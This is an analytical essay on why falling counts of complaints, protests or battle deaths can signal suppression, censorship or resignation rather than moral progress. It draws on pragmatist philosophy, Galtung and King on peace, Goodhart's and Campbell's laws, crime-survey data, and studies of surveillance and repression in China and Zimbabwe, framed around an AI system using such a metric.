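# When measured conflict falls through suppression: repression, silence and resignation as false signs of moral progress

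## What is a friction metric, and why use one to judge moral progress?

A friction metric is a count of expressed conflict or grievance, such as protests, battle deaths, petitions or complaints, that people use as a measure of improvement, with a lower count taken to be better. If residents of a hypothetical town lodge 400 complaints against the police one year and 200 the next, the town has improved by this metric. But the two figures don't show why complaints halved, and the possible reasons differ greatly in moral terms.

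Perhaps complaints fell because the police chief dismissed the officers who had been beating suspects and compensated the people they had hurt. That would be redress, which means ending or repairing the wrong that people complain of. Or perhaps officers started calling at complainants' homes, front-desk staff stopped handing out forms, and the council evicted the families who complained most. These are examples of suppression, which means lowering the expression or recording of a grievance without redress, by force, surveillance, censorship, reprisal or removal of the people concerned. Residents may also have complained for years without result and given up, and the younger ones may now regard beatings at the station as normal for people like them. This is resignation, which means ceasing to protest, or to feel wronged, because change seems impossible or the treatment seems normal. All three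 could occur in the same town, and fear of reprisal can turn into resignation over time. Complaints can also fall for ordinary reasons, such as a shrinking population.

The case for counting friction begins with doubt about whether anyone knows what a just town looks like. Someone who did know could compare a town with that standard directly and would have little use for counting friction. Pragmatist philosophers, who judge ideas by how they work out in practice, have built an account of moral progress around the same doubt.

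### Progress from a problem

Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, gives two reasons to hesitate before defining moral progress as movement towards an ideal society. Human societies vary so much that a single best outcome is hard to believe in, and people have often used talk of progress to disparage and coerce societies they thought backward. But he also finds the idea of moral progress hard to give up, because slavery and child labour persist, and anyone who wants to end them needs some way to describe what an improvement would be.

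John Dewey, the American pragmatist, offered a way to judge moral progress without an ideal endpoint. On Fuerstein's reading, Dewey holds that people act mostly from habit. As technology, the environment and culture change, old habits come to frustrate somebody. When the frustration is bad enough, people notice that something is wrong, put it into words and deliberate about it. At that stage they have a problem, and they try out other arrangements. Progress occurs when a new arrangement leaves people more satisfied with the social order, provided that their satisfaction rests on careful deliberation, good information and sympathy with others. Fuerstein calls this "deep satisfaction" to distinguish it from mere contentment.

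His example is the expansion of women's rights in the twentieth century. Urban life and economic change opened workplaces to women, and dissatisfaction with the old rules grew. Social movements supplied new concepts and arguments, institutions and men's behaviour changed, and some of women's frustrations durably eased. New frustrations then appeared and the process began again. A friction metric is plausible because discontent falls once reform succeeds. Before that, however, discontent deepens and spreads, and its spread produces the reform.

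Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, has tried to turn Dewey's picture into a method. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), he describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to", meaning that people achieve it by overcoming the problems of their current situation. He works from historical cases: the abolition of chattel slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann explains that Kitcher regards morality as a "social technology", which our ancestors invented because their sympathy for one another was limited. He therefore rejects what he calls the Discovery View, that moral progress consists in finding moral truths that hold independently of anyone's mind. Residents of the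 invented town can know that beatings in custody are a problem, and that ending them would be an improvement, without picturing a perfect police force.

Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) gives the method in eleven principles, under the name democratic contractualism. The idea is to settle moral problems through an inclusive, informed and sympathetic conversation among everyone affected. Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, reprints the principles, and the basic criterion of progress comes from putting a few of them together:

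- A situation is a candidate problem ("prima facie morally problematic") if some individual or group resents the fact that the accepted moral framework permits it.
- A proposal is a justified resolution just in case an ideal conversation would endorse the change from the old situation to the new one. Such a conversation includes the perspectives of all stakeholders, admits only proposals and supporting judgments that fit the best available information, and requires the participants to engage with one another.
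- A change in moral practice is progressive just in case people would retain it through an indefinitely continuing series of justified resolutions.

Resentment opens an inquiry but does not decide it. Kitcher (2022), in *Naturalising Kant*, describes how the inquiry would run. No society can hear every case, so it first ranks complaints by urgency, putting first those that would bring the most relief if they proved justified and were addressed. It then examines whether the people who feel oppressed are justified in feeling so, and looks for a remedy only if they are. A man who resents his neighbour's right to vote has therefore raised a possible problem, but the participants in an inclusive conversation would presumably dismiss it. Kitcher also wants regular reviews on behalf of people who do not complain at all.

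The other two criteria concern what people would endorse and what they would go on retaining, and nobody can observe an indefinitely long series of conversations. This need not be a problem for Kitcher, who uses the ideal to expose flaws in present arrangements and show where to look for improvements, but it makes tracking progress year by year harder. Of the conditions in the list, resentment most readily leaves public traces, because resentful people sometimes march, sign petitions and file complaints.

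### Living together without agreement

AI researchers face a version of the same doubt when they ask what goals an AI system should have. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind but writing in their own name, discuss this in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with ample time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of values. They find it in "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should be guided by what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

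Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace with a different postulate and still have a consistent geometry. They reject the axiom partly on empirical grounds, since many disagreements seem to survive education, information and time to think. They also worry about coercion, because anyone who tries to implement the one true set of values will tend to treat people who do not share those values as illegitimate.

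"Rather than minimizing disagreement, we propose to focus on resolving conflict," they write. Disagreement does not always lead to conflict. Christians affirm that each person has a soul and Buddhists deny it, yet they can live next door to each other without settling the matter. But when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, two communities' norms collide and some institution has to deal with it. On this view, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold a diverse society together, and shared values are not required. The quilt in the title comes from the pragmatist Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing many different patches together.

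For AI systems, the group recommends access to more context, norms that communities can adjust for themselves, and authority spread over several overlapping bodies. It also recommends that systems keep adapting through social feedback, learning from people's approval of appropriate conduct and disapproval of inappropriate conduct. This last recommendation is the closest to a friction metric. A falling count of grievances could look like the same kind of signal at the scale of a whole society.

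Still, neither Kitcher nor Leibo and colleagues propose counting conflicts. Kitcher's test is a conversation. Leibo and colleagues say that living together "goes beyond simply achieving a stable state of peace with minimal conflict", and they acknowledge that coercion is one thing that can keep a society stable. A friction metric is one crude way of putting their shared idea into practice, and both might well reject it.

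### Why a count would appeal

Suppose an engineer has to give an AI system a working measure of whether a city is becoming a better place to live together. If she starts from justice, she has to choose a theory of it. Leibo and colleagues point out that cultures variously understand fairness as equal shares, allocation by need, reward for effort, and respect for an established hierarchy, and she would grade the city differently under each. Counting conflicts seems to let her avoid the choice, because people who hold different views of fairness can agree on how many riots there were last year.

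A count also rests on events that people can observe and record, such as marches, whereas the verdict of an ideal conversation is hypothetical. The engineer can update the count every month or year, so the system can compare the periods before and after a policy and revise its advice. This somewhat resembles pragmatism. Kitcher models moral inquiry on the natural sciences, whose methods began as tentative suggestions and improved as investigators learned from successes and failures.

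A friction metric is less free of theory than it looks. Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher close to Dewey, models progress as a process of learning and solving problems, and Fuerstein asks how such an account can distinguish the problems of the oppressed from those of their oppressors. Opponents of immigration in the United States regard immigration as a problem and tight restrictions as a plausible solution. Jaeggi regards their movement as a failure to learn, but Fuerstein, who shares her politics, doubts that she can justify that verdict without relying on substantive values. The same difficulty arises for a count of complaints. If the engineer gives every complaint the same weight, a slaveholder's petition against abolition offsets a slave's petition for it, but to weight them differently she needs a theory of justice.

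She also has to decide what to count. The usual indicators record rather different things.

| Indicator | One unit of the count | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Protest events | A march, strike, sit-in or riot that a reporter, police force or monitoring group noted | Grievances that people press together and in public |
| Battle deaths | A person killed in fighting between organised armed groups | Open armed conflict |
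| Petitions | A written request to an authority, or a signature on one | Grievances that people bring to those in power |
| Complaints | A case that someone lodges with a police force, employer, regulator or ombudsman | Grievances about particular treatment by a particular body |
| Surveys | An answer to a question about satisfaction, trust or fair treatment | Discontent that people are willing to state to an interviewer |

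Battle deaths measure harm directly, and the person killed need not have expressed any grievance. The other indicators depend on people saying or doing something to show discontent. Surveys come closest to actively looking for discontent, since interviewers approach people who might never have filed a form or joined a march.

All of these indicators relate most closely to Kitcher's first criterion, but they match it only loosely. The criterion concerns resentment, and most of the indicators record what people do about resentment rather than the feeling itself. None of them records whether the complaint was warranted or whether the people affected would endorse whatever ended it.

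### Negative and positive peace

People distinguished quiet societies from just ones long before anyone thought of asking a machine to judge the difference. Martin Luther King Jr. did so in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), his reply to eight clergymen who had called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely". King complained that white moderates cared more about order than about justice, and that they preferred a "negative peace", the absence of tension, to a "positive peace", the presence of justice.

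King's letter also describes a lull in protest that could be mistaken for progress. In September 1962, he writes, the city's merchants promised to take down their humiliating racial signs, and local Black leaders agreed in return to a moratorium on all demonstrations. Months passed and the signs stayed up. A count of these groups' demonstrations that autumn would have been low because the leaders were relying on a promise that the merchants did not keep. The campaigners had not given up, since they fully intended to return. This is another reason to be careful about treating a lack of protest as evidence that a grievance has been redressed.

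When the demonstrators did return, they meant to raise the tension. King explains that nonviolent direct action aims to create a crisis that forces a community which has refused to negotiate to confront the issue. In his account, the demonstrators exposed a conflict that already existed rather than creating one. A friction metric would score the campaign as deterioration. If King was right that the campaign was a necessary stage on the way to justice, the metric would show the wrong direction of change for as long as the campaign lasted. He also describes Black residents so worn down by long oppression that they "have adjusted to segregation". This is resignation in the sense used here, and no count of protests would register it.

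The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung gave the two terms their standard academic definitions. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) begins with the narrow idea of violence as intentional bodily harm. If peace is only the absence of that, he argues, "highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace". He therefore widens the definition of violence to include any influence that keeps people's actual physical and mental realisation below what was possible for them. Under this definition, a death from tuberculosis today counts as violence because the world has the medical resources to prevent it, whereas a death from the disease in the eighteenth century may have been unavoidable and so would not count.

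This allows for violence with no identifiable attacker. Galtung calls it personal violence when one husband beats his wife, and structural violence, or social injustice, when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance. Positive peace is the absence of structural violence. Negative peace is the absence of personal violence, which in practice means the absence of open violence, whatever injustice remains.

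King's negative peace requires more quiet than Galtung's. A city full of peaceful marches has negative peace by Galtung's definition, since nobody is being hurt, but it still has the tension that King's moderates wanted to avoid. Battle deaths therefore track something close to Galtung's notion, and protests and complaints track something closer to King's. An AI system that treated all of them as friction would be pursuing both kinds of negative peace, and would score a society lower for peaceful marches as well as for killings.

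Galtung still values negative peace. He refuses to rank it against positive peace and says that to realise even one of them is "no mean achievement". A ceasefire that leaves an unjust border in place still saves lives. He objects to caring about personal violence alone because he thinks it leads very easily to accepting "law and order" societies. In such societies, he says, violence is stored up like the force in a compressed mattress spring and shows only when the mattress falls apart. He is also wary of any rule that merely requires people to reduce violence, even if it covers both personal and structural violence. Under such a rule, any reduction would be acceptable, however small, regardless of how much future violence an arrangement was likely to produce.

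Anyone who measures positive peace directly, instead of friction, has to say what people could have been. Galtung admits that this is "highly problematic" beyond bodily health, and he falls back on values that command fairly wide agreement. He would call it violence if fewer people can read than could have learned to, because almost everyone values literacy, but not if fewer people are Christian than could have been. An engineer who chose a friction metric because people disagree about justice would therefore need them to agree on values if she measured positive peace instead.

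## How can measured conflict fall while the injustice stays?

A wrong enters an official count only after several other things have happened. The victim has to regard it as a wrong and complain about it, and somebody in an office has to write the complaint down. A simple accounting model separates these steps. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

C = W × f × v × r

Here C is the number of complaints recorded in a year and W is the number of wrongs. The factor f is the share of wrongs that victims feel to be wrongs. The voice rate, v, is the share of felt wrongs that people express, and the recording rate, r, is the share of expressed grievances that is recorded.

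In a hypothetical city, the police commit 10,000 wrongs a year (W), from humiliating searches to beatings. The victims regard 80% of these as wrongs (f = 0.8), which leaves 8,000. They complain about half of those (v = 0.5), or 4,000, and clerks record 90% of the complaints (r = 0.9), so the city publishes a figure of 3,600. Halving any one of the four factors lowers that figure to 1,800. Because W can halve in two very different ways, there are five routes to the same number.

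| What happened | W | f | v | r | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3,600 |
| Redress: the police stop half of the abuse | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Removal: the city expels the people who suffered half of the abuse | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Resignation: victims come to see half as many of the incidents as wrongs | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
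| Intimidation: half as many victims dare to complain | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Censorship: clerks record half as many complaints | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1,800 |

Readers cannot tell from the published figure alone which of these happened. The row for resignation covers people who have stopped feeling wronged, perhaps because their wishes have shrunk to fit their options (an "adaptive preference"). If people still feel wronged but see no point in complaining, v falls instead, and they cannot be distinguished in the figures from people who are afraid.

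In practice, a decline in complaints would probably combine several routes, and because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large fall. If f, v and r each drop by a fifth, recorded complaints fall to about 1,843 with no change in how the police behave. Complaints can also fall while police conduct gets worse. If the number of wrongs the police commit rises by half, from 10,000 to 15,000, while intimidation halves the voice rate, the city records 2,700 complaints, a quarter fewer than before.

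The model is crude. It leaves out false complaints and gives a rough search the same weight as a near-fatal beating. It also treats the factors as independent, although officers who threaten a complainant both lower v and add a wrong to W. For battle deaths, f and v drop out, and the measured count depends only on the number of deaths and the recording rate.

### Removing the people who would complain

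The rows for redress and removal are identical, which is the most troubling feature of the table. Suppose half of the abuse falls on the residents of one district, and the council demolishes the district and drives them out of the city. The next year the police commit 5,000 fewer wrongs because the people they used to beat are gone, but they treat everyone who remains as before.

The expulsion is itself a wrong, and probably a worse one than most of those it replaced. If 2,000 people lost their homes, the true number of wrongs that year is 7,000 rather than 5,000. But those people now live out of reach of the city's complaint office, so the voice rate for this wrong is close to zero and the count stays at 1,800. Dividing complaints by population does little to correct this when the police concentrated their abuse on a small group. If the expelled residents made up a tenth of the city, complaints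 per head still fall by 44%.

### Telling the routes apart

Statisticians face the same difficulty with New York's 311 line, which residents use to report problems such as fallen trees and broken heating. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may seldom call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that if analysts discard duplicate reports of the same incident, they cannot tell these two cases apart from the remaining reports alone.

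Liu and colleagues solve this by keeping the duplic
reports. Once a first report establishes that a tree is down, they count the further reports that arrive before the city inspects it or a fixed period ends. Suppose they observe 50 fallen trees for ten days each and 100 further reports come in. Over those 500 tree-days, the rate is 0.2 reports per tree per day. If reports arrive at a steady average rate, a newly fallen tree will wait five days on average for its first report. They applied the method to requests about New York's street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020, and found that people in downtown Manhattan reported comparable incidents at three times the rate of people in Queens.

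Counting duplicate reports works for trees because many passers-by can see them. A beating in a cell may have one victim and no willing witness, so there would be few duplicates to count even in a city where everyone complained freely.

Without duplicates, researchers need outside information. One case study in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) tried to estimate the total number of injuries from interpersonal violence using only records of patients admitted to hospital, as if every outpatient case had gone unreported. Every variable used to explain reporting also helped to explain the true rate of injury, and the researchers could separate the two only by imposing constraints on the model. A police crackdown raises the same problem in a severe form, because it is likely to change both how often the police wrong people and how willing people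 are to complain. The obvious remedy is a second, independent measurement, which the complaint count doesn't provide.

### Complaints that rise as treatment improves

Measured conflict can also rise while injustice falls. Suppose a new police chief disciplines violent officers and wrongs fall from 10,000 to 7,000. Residents notice that complaints now have consequences, and the voice rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The city records 7,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 4,032 complaints, 12% more than before, although wrongs have fallen by 30%. With 7,000 wrongs, any voice rate above about 0.71 would have raised the count.

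A complaint count accurately tracks changes in the number of wrongs if f, v and r stay constant, even if they are low. For example, a voice rate of 5% is enough to follow a trend if it is 5% every year. The count would also be accurate if changes in the factors cancelled out, but the count alone can't show whether they did. Comparing two places is harder because both must have the same combined rate, and the rates in Manhattan and Queens differ even for complaints about trees.

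The three rates are unlikely to stay constant when the accused government also shapes them. It runs the police stations that take complaints, it can protect or punish people who complain, and through schools and the press it influences what people regard as normal treatment. Reform tends to raise the rates because it gives people reasons to speak, and reformers often teach them to name what was done to them, as the women's movements in Fuerstein's account did. Repression tends to lower the rates. The count therefore tends to understate progress under governments that reform and overstate it under governments that repress. In this example, the reforming chief ends the year with 4,032 complaints, while a chief who merely frightened people ends it with 1,800.

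### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists have long studied a version of this problem, which they call the "dark figure". *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) defines it as the occurrences that are crimes by some criteria but do not appear in the statistics of the agency that supplied the data. In the model, the dark figure is the gap between W and C.

The National Crime Victimization Survey estimates the gap in the United States by asking a sample of the public what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that the police learned of about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations in 2024. The reasons it lists for not telling the police fit the model fairly well. Some victims fear reprisal, some believe the police would not or could not help, and some think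 the matter too trivial.

The reporting share can also change quickly, at least as the survey measures it. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Crime and year | Estimated victimisations | Share reported to police | Implied number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, 2023 | 731,620 | 42.4% | about 310,000 |
| Robbery, 2024 | 642,150 | 73.4% | about 471,000 |
| Rape or sexual assault, 2023 | 481,020 | 46.0% | about 221,000 |
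| Rape or sexual assault, 2024 | 560,890 | 23.6% | about 132,000 |

On these estimates, reported robberies rose by about half while total robberies fell by 12%, and reported rapes and sexual assaults fell by 40% while the estimated total rose by 17%. That fall in reports is the kind of false sign of progress that a friction metric can give. The estimates are uncertain, because the 2024 figures come from half of the usual sample (the other half answered a new questionnaire) and the changes in the totals were not statistically significant, although the changes in the reporting shares were. The table shows that a plausible shift in reporting is large enough to reverse the apparent direction of a trend, but it does not establish that rape became more common in 2024.

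The Office for National Statistics, in its crime bulletin for the year ending June 2026, says that police-recorded violence in England and Wales has increased greatly since 2015, mainly because the police got better at recording it. Its household survey estimates that violent incidents fell from 1.5 million in the year ending March 2016 to 939,000 in the latest year. The office calls the police figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". But when recorded crime rose by 13% in the year to June 2017, a statistician at the office said that some of the increase in incidents was real (Ashmore, *Police recorded crime rises 13%*).

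Police and survey figures can also move together. In *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, Asher (2026) notes that the American survey and the police figures have mostly followed similar paths. Violent crime fell by 9.3% in 2025 according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025*, and by 25%, excluding simple assault, according to Truman and Tapp (2026) in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. If both figures were exactly right and covered the same crimes, the share of crimes that victims report and police record would have had to rise by about a fifth. But the survey's standard errors are large enough for chance alone to explain the gap. In a country where reporting and recording rates change slowly, a police count can therefore be a fair guide to the direction of change.

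Surveys also miss some crime. Biderman and Reiss argue that all crime statistics, including surveys, reflect how an institution has defined and processed what people told it. For example, the new American questionnaire yields 28.7 violent victimisations per 1,000 people for 2024, while the old one yields 23.3. British interviewers visit households but not prisons or care homes, so the survey stops covering people when the state locks them up.

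Police beatings are harder to count than robberies, partly because the victim has to report them to the police or to a body that answers to the same government. Fear is likely to stop a larger share of these victims from reporting, and the people who keep the records have a stake in what they show.

### When officials aim at the count

A count can mislead without anyone trying to influence it. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) examines New Yorkers' complaints about heating and hot water. Among buildings in similar condition, the neighbourhoods that under-reported had higher unemployment, larger minority populations and more residents with limited English. An analyst who knows about such a gap can allow for it, and the trend remains usable if the gap is stable. The trend can become less reliable once officials have something to gain from a lower number.

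In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". This is now known as Goodhart's law, and he explains its background in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart says he meant the line as a joke and based it on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known form, that a measure stops being useful once people adopt it as their target.

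Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the original regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In the imaginary city, if f, v and r had stayed at their starting values for ten years, recorded complaints would have equalled 36% of wrongs every year, and an analyst would have been right to rely on that. Now the mayor promises to halve complaints. Redress would mean disciplining officers and perhaps fighting their union, whereas telling front-desk staff to stop handing out forms takes almost no effort and works within a week. The mayor need not even give the order, as long as nobody asks how the figures came down. Goodhart also mentions that authorities that have set a target like to claim success, and may choose to overlook manipulation by the people they oversee.

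The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The first part of what people now call Campbell's law resembles Goodhart's: the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second part is that the indicator will then tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In the model, Goodhart's law implies that the 36% will stop holding. Campbell's law implies that W may also rise if officers start threatening complainants to improve the figures.

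Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, but several of his cases are similar to this one. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording citizens' complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crimes, and this was hard to detect because nobody else kept a record of the complaints. The pressure also affected the courts, where burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed. Campbell also cites research on President Nixon's crackdown on crime, which apparently changed mainly the crime statistics, because police forces under-recorded offences and moved others into less serious categories.

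Even death counts can be distorted. During the Vietnam War, the American military began counting enemy bodies left on the battlefield because its earlier casualty estimates were not credible. Commanders then judged units by the count, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell partly blames this incentive for the My Lai massacre. That interpretation would be hard to prove, but the incentive is clear enough.

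Campbell also notes that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently had little political use. By the same reasoning, a city's complaint figures are least likely to be distorted when nobody's promotion depends on them. If a mayor announces them as the official measure of progress, every police station has a reason to lower v and r.

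## Does repression remove discontent or only hide it?

Repression can reduce the number of protests without changing anyone's mind, because frightened people keep their views to themselves. It could also change minds, for instance if the police break up the groups that spread dissenting ideas. Some people in authoritarian states may stay quiet mainly because they approve of what the government does. These explanations are hard to tell apart where answering questions honestly can be dangerous, but researchers have found a few ways around this problem.

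### Fear and the willingness to dissent

Repression usually coincides with other things, such as propaganda or an economic crisis, so its effects are hard to isolate. In *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lauren Young studied fear on its own through an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the ruling party has used violence against its opponents since independence. She randomly assigned participants to either an exercise that induced mild fear or a neutral one. She then measured their willingness to dissent with hypothetical questions and a test of their actual behavior.

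The frightened participants were much less willing to dissent on both measures. Stanford FSI's *Psychology of Political Risk in Autocracy* (2016), an earlier summary of the experiment, reports a 14–23% fall in the behavioural measure. Fear also made participants more averse to risk and more pessimistic about the factors people weigh when deciding whether to dissent.

Participants were randomly assigned to the exercises, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to come from a difference in their grievances. In the complaint model, the exercise lowered the voice rate, v, without changing the number of wrongs, W. A visit from the secret police would presumably have a larger effect than this mild exercise. But the mood the exercise created probably passed quickly, so the experiment can't show how long fear keeps people quiet.

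### Police surveillance in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition technology to test whether surveillance reduces unrest outside an experiment. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They then searched about three million government contracts and identified 28,023 that public security bodies had signed with facial-recognition firms. Only about a quarter of the unrest episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott.

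Chinese police forces seem to buy the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly beforehand. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Other evidence suggests that Chinese localities spend more on surveillance after many protests, especially violent ones, but that the subject of the protests makes no significant difference. This is what one would expect if officials were reacting more to the expression of grievances than to the grievances themselves.

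The researchers used weather to test whether facial recognition reduces unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison of places with more and less of it would be misleading. They used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder and visibility, for the combinations that went with more local unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether such weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition technology.

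It did, with each additional standard deviation in the stock cutting the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where the police had bought facial recognition and cameras together. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect of this kind. This counts against the explanation that prefectures that buy new technology are better governed and so have residents who are less inclined to protest.

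The study's use of weather makes it particularly relevant to hidden discontent, because rain and thunder mostly change how easily people can gather in the street or the police can respond. They probably don't change what people think of the local government, although Beraja and colleagues point out that extreme weather can cause hardship and expose a poor official response. So the technology seems to have made existing discontent less likely to turn into unrest, and nothing in the results suggests that it made people more content.

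The result concerns only the part of unrest that varies with the weather, so it doesn't mean that unrest as a whole fell by a quarter. The main estimate is also statistically rather weak, though it gets stronger with a full set of controls, and the researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. They also found that police forces hired fewer people after buying the technology and shifted towards desk jobs. Anyone who measured repression by the number of officers on the street might therefore have thought that it had eased too.

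Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, offers a theory of why surveillance is useful to dictators. A dictator who fears an uprising can arrest opponents or buy support with public services. Arresting the most committed opponents, whom Xu calls radicals, is cheaper, but the dictator has to know who they are, and people who fear arrest hide their views. Without that information, the dictator has to spend money on services for everyone, hoping to satisfy moderate opponents enough that they stay at home. Digital surveillance makes radicals easier to find, so Xu predicts more arrests and fewer services.

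Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Chinese central government began to fund in 2001. It started with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so he could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes in those that did not yet have it. After a county completed its system, arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell.

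The counties might have differed in ways that also affected repression. Xu used several methods to allow for this, but they cannot fully rule it out. If he is right, surveillance both lowers v and raises W, because the arrests are new wrongs and the loss of services gives people more to complain about.

Quiet produced by surveillance may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring in China produces routine compliance because people regulate their own behaviour and watch one another. They add that this effect fades as people get used to surveillance and revise their estimates of the risk of disobeying. In that case, public discontent could rise again without any new injustice, because people had become less afraid.

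### When repression provokes protest

Evidence from Zimbabwe also suggests that repression can make people more willing to protest. Two days after the July 2018 election, soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders in the capital, Harare, and killed seven people. A wave of arrests, beatings and abductions followed. Between July and November, interviewers called a panel of mostly urban Zimbabweans five times, reaching between 219 and 242 people each time. They used WhatsApp, whose encryption made it unlikely that the government could listen in. They asked respondents whether anyone in their community had been threatened or assaulted or had lost property because of their politics, and how likely the respondents themselves were to join a protest.

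This made it possible to compare people who had recently learned of local repression with people who had not. Among supporters of the opposition or of no party, learning of it raised willingness to protest by 0.54 points on a four-point scale. That is a large change, because the average among people who had encountered neither repression nor dissent was only 0.75, just below "a little bit likely". People who encountered repression also felt warmer towards the opposition, and there was weaker evidence that they were angrier. Supporters of the ruling party barely changed. By the next round of calls, a few weeks later, the effect on willingness to protest was no longer detectable.

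Over the same weeks, respondents reported less open dissent in their communities than before the election. Some of this must be due to the end of the campaign, since wearing opposition party clothing counted as one sign of dissent. Still, visible dissent fell just after the crackdown while opponents and unaffiliated people who had encountered repression were becoming more willing to protest, a change that a count of visible dissent would have missed.

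These results are compatible with Young's experiment. Her exercise produced fear, whereas real repression can also produce anger, and which dominates probably depends on the circumstances. The panel interviews took place when the president was new and the government's strength was uncertain, and the repression was far less severe than mass killing. Timing may also matter. Xu cites research finding that police in Guatemala destroyed opposition groups when they repeatedly targeted secret organising, but provoked more dissent when they attacked protests already under way. Surveillance helps a government act at the earlier stage, when few people are watching.

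So repression does not reliably lower protest counts. A clumsy crackdown may raise them, at least for a while. A misleading fall is more likely when a government identifies its opponents early and deals with them quietly.

### How censorship thins the record

Even when people do protest, the event still has to be recorded, and many protest datasets come from news reports. The unrest figures in the facial-recognition study come from the GDELT Project, which uses software to extract events from news articles around the world. More than 100 outlets supplied its coverage of China from 2014 to 2020. The project greatly expanded its sources in 2014, so someone who compared 2013 with 2014 could easily mistake better coverage for growing unrest. Censorship lowers the recording rate, r, so it can make unrest appear to fall.

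For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could delete them, and later checked which had disappeared. Posts that criticised the government, its leaders or its policies were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring people together in the street, and removed them whether they supported or opposed the government.

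This pattern makes a friction metric hard to interpret. Anyone who read the surviving posts would find many complaints but few posts about gatherings, and might conclude that people did not feel strongly enough to act. A metric based on online complaints could hold steady while one based on recorded protests fell. Any dataset built from the surviving posts, including text for training AI systems, would have the same gaps.

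Foreign reporters can fill some of the gaps, but they have biases of their own. In *Filtering Revolution* (2015), Matthew Baum and Yuri Zhukov compared newspaper coverage from 113 countries with detailed records of the 2011 uprising in Libya. Newspapers in non-democratic countries underreported protests against the regime and largely ignored government atrocities, while they overreported atrocities by rebels. Newspapers in democracies showed the opposite pattern. So a dataset built from both kinds of newspaper can show conflict rising or falling when only the mix of outlets has changed.

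Censorship might also affect the results on facial recognition. If the prefectures that bought the technology also put more pressure on journalists, unrest could have disappeared from the news while continuing in the street. In reply, Beraja and colleagues cite work by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, who found that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest. Some scholars think that the central government benefits from reports of local unrest, because it learns from them what local officials are hiding. Beraja and colleagues also compared their data with counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, and found very similar levels. They found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats too, although censors presumably regard some of these as more sensitive than others.

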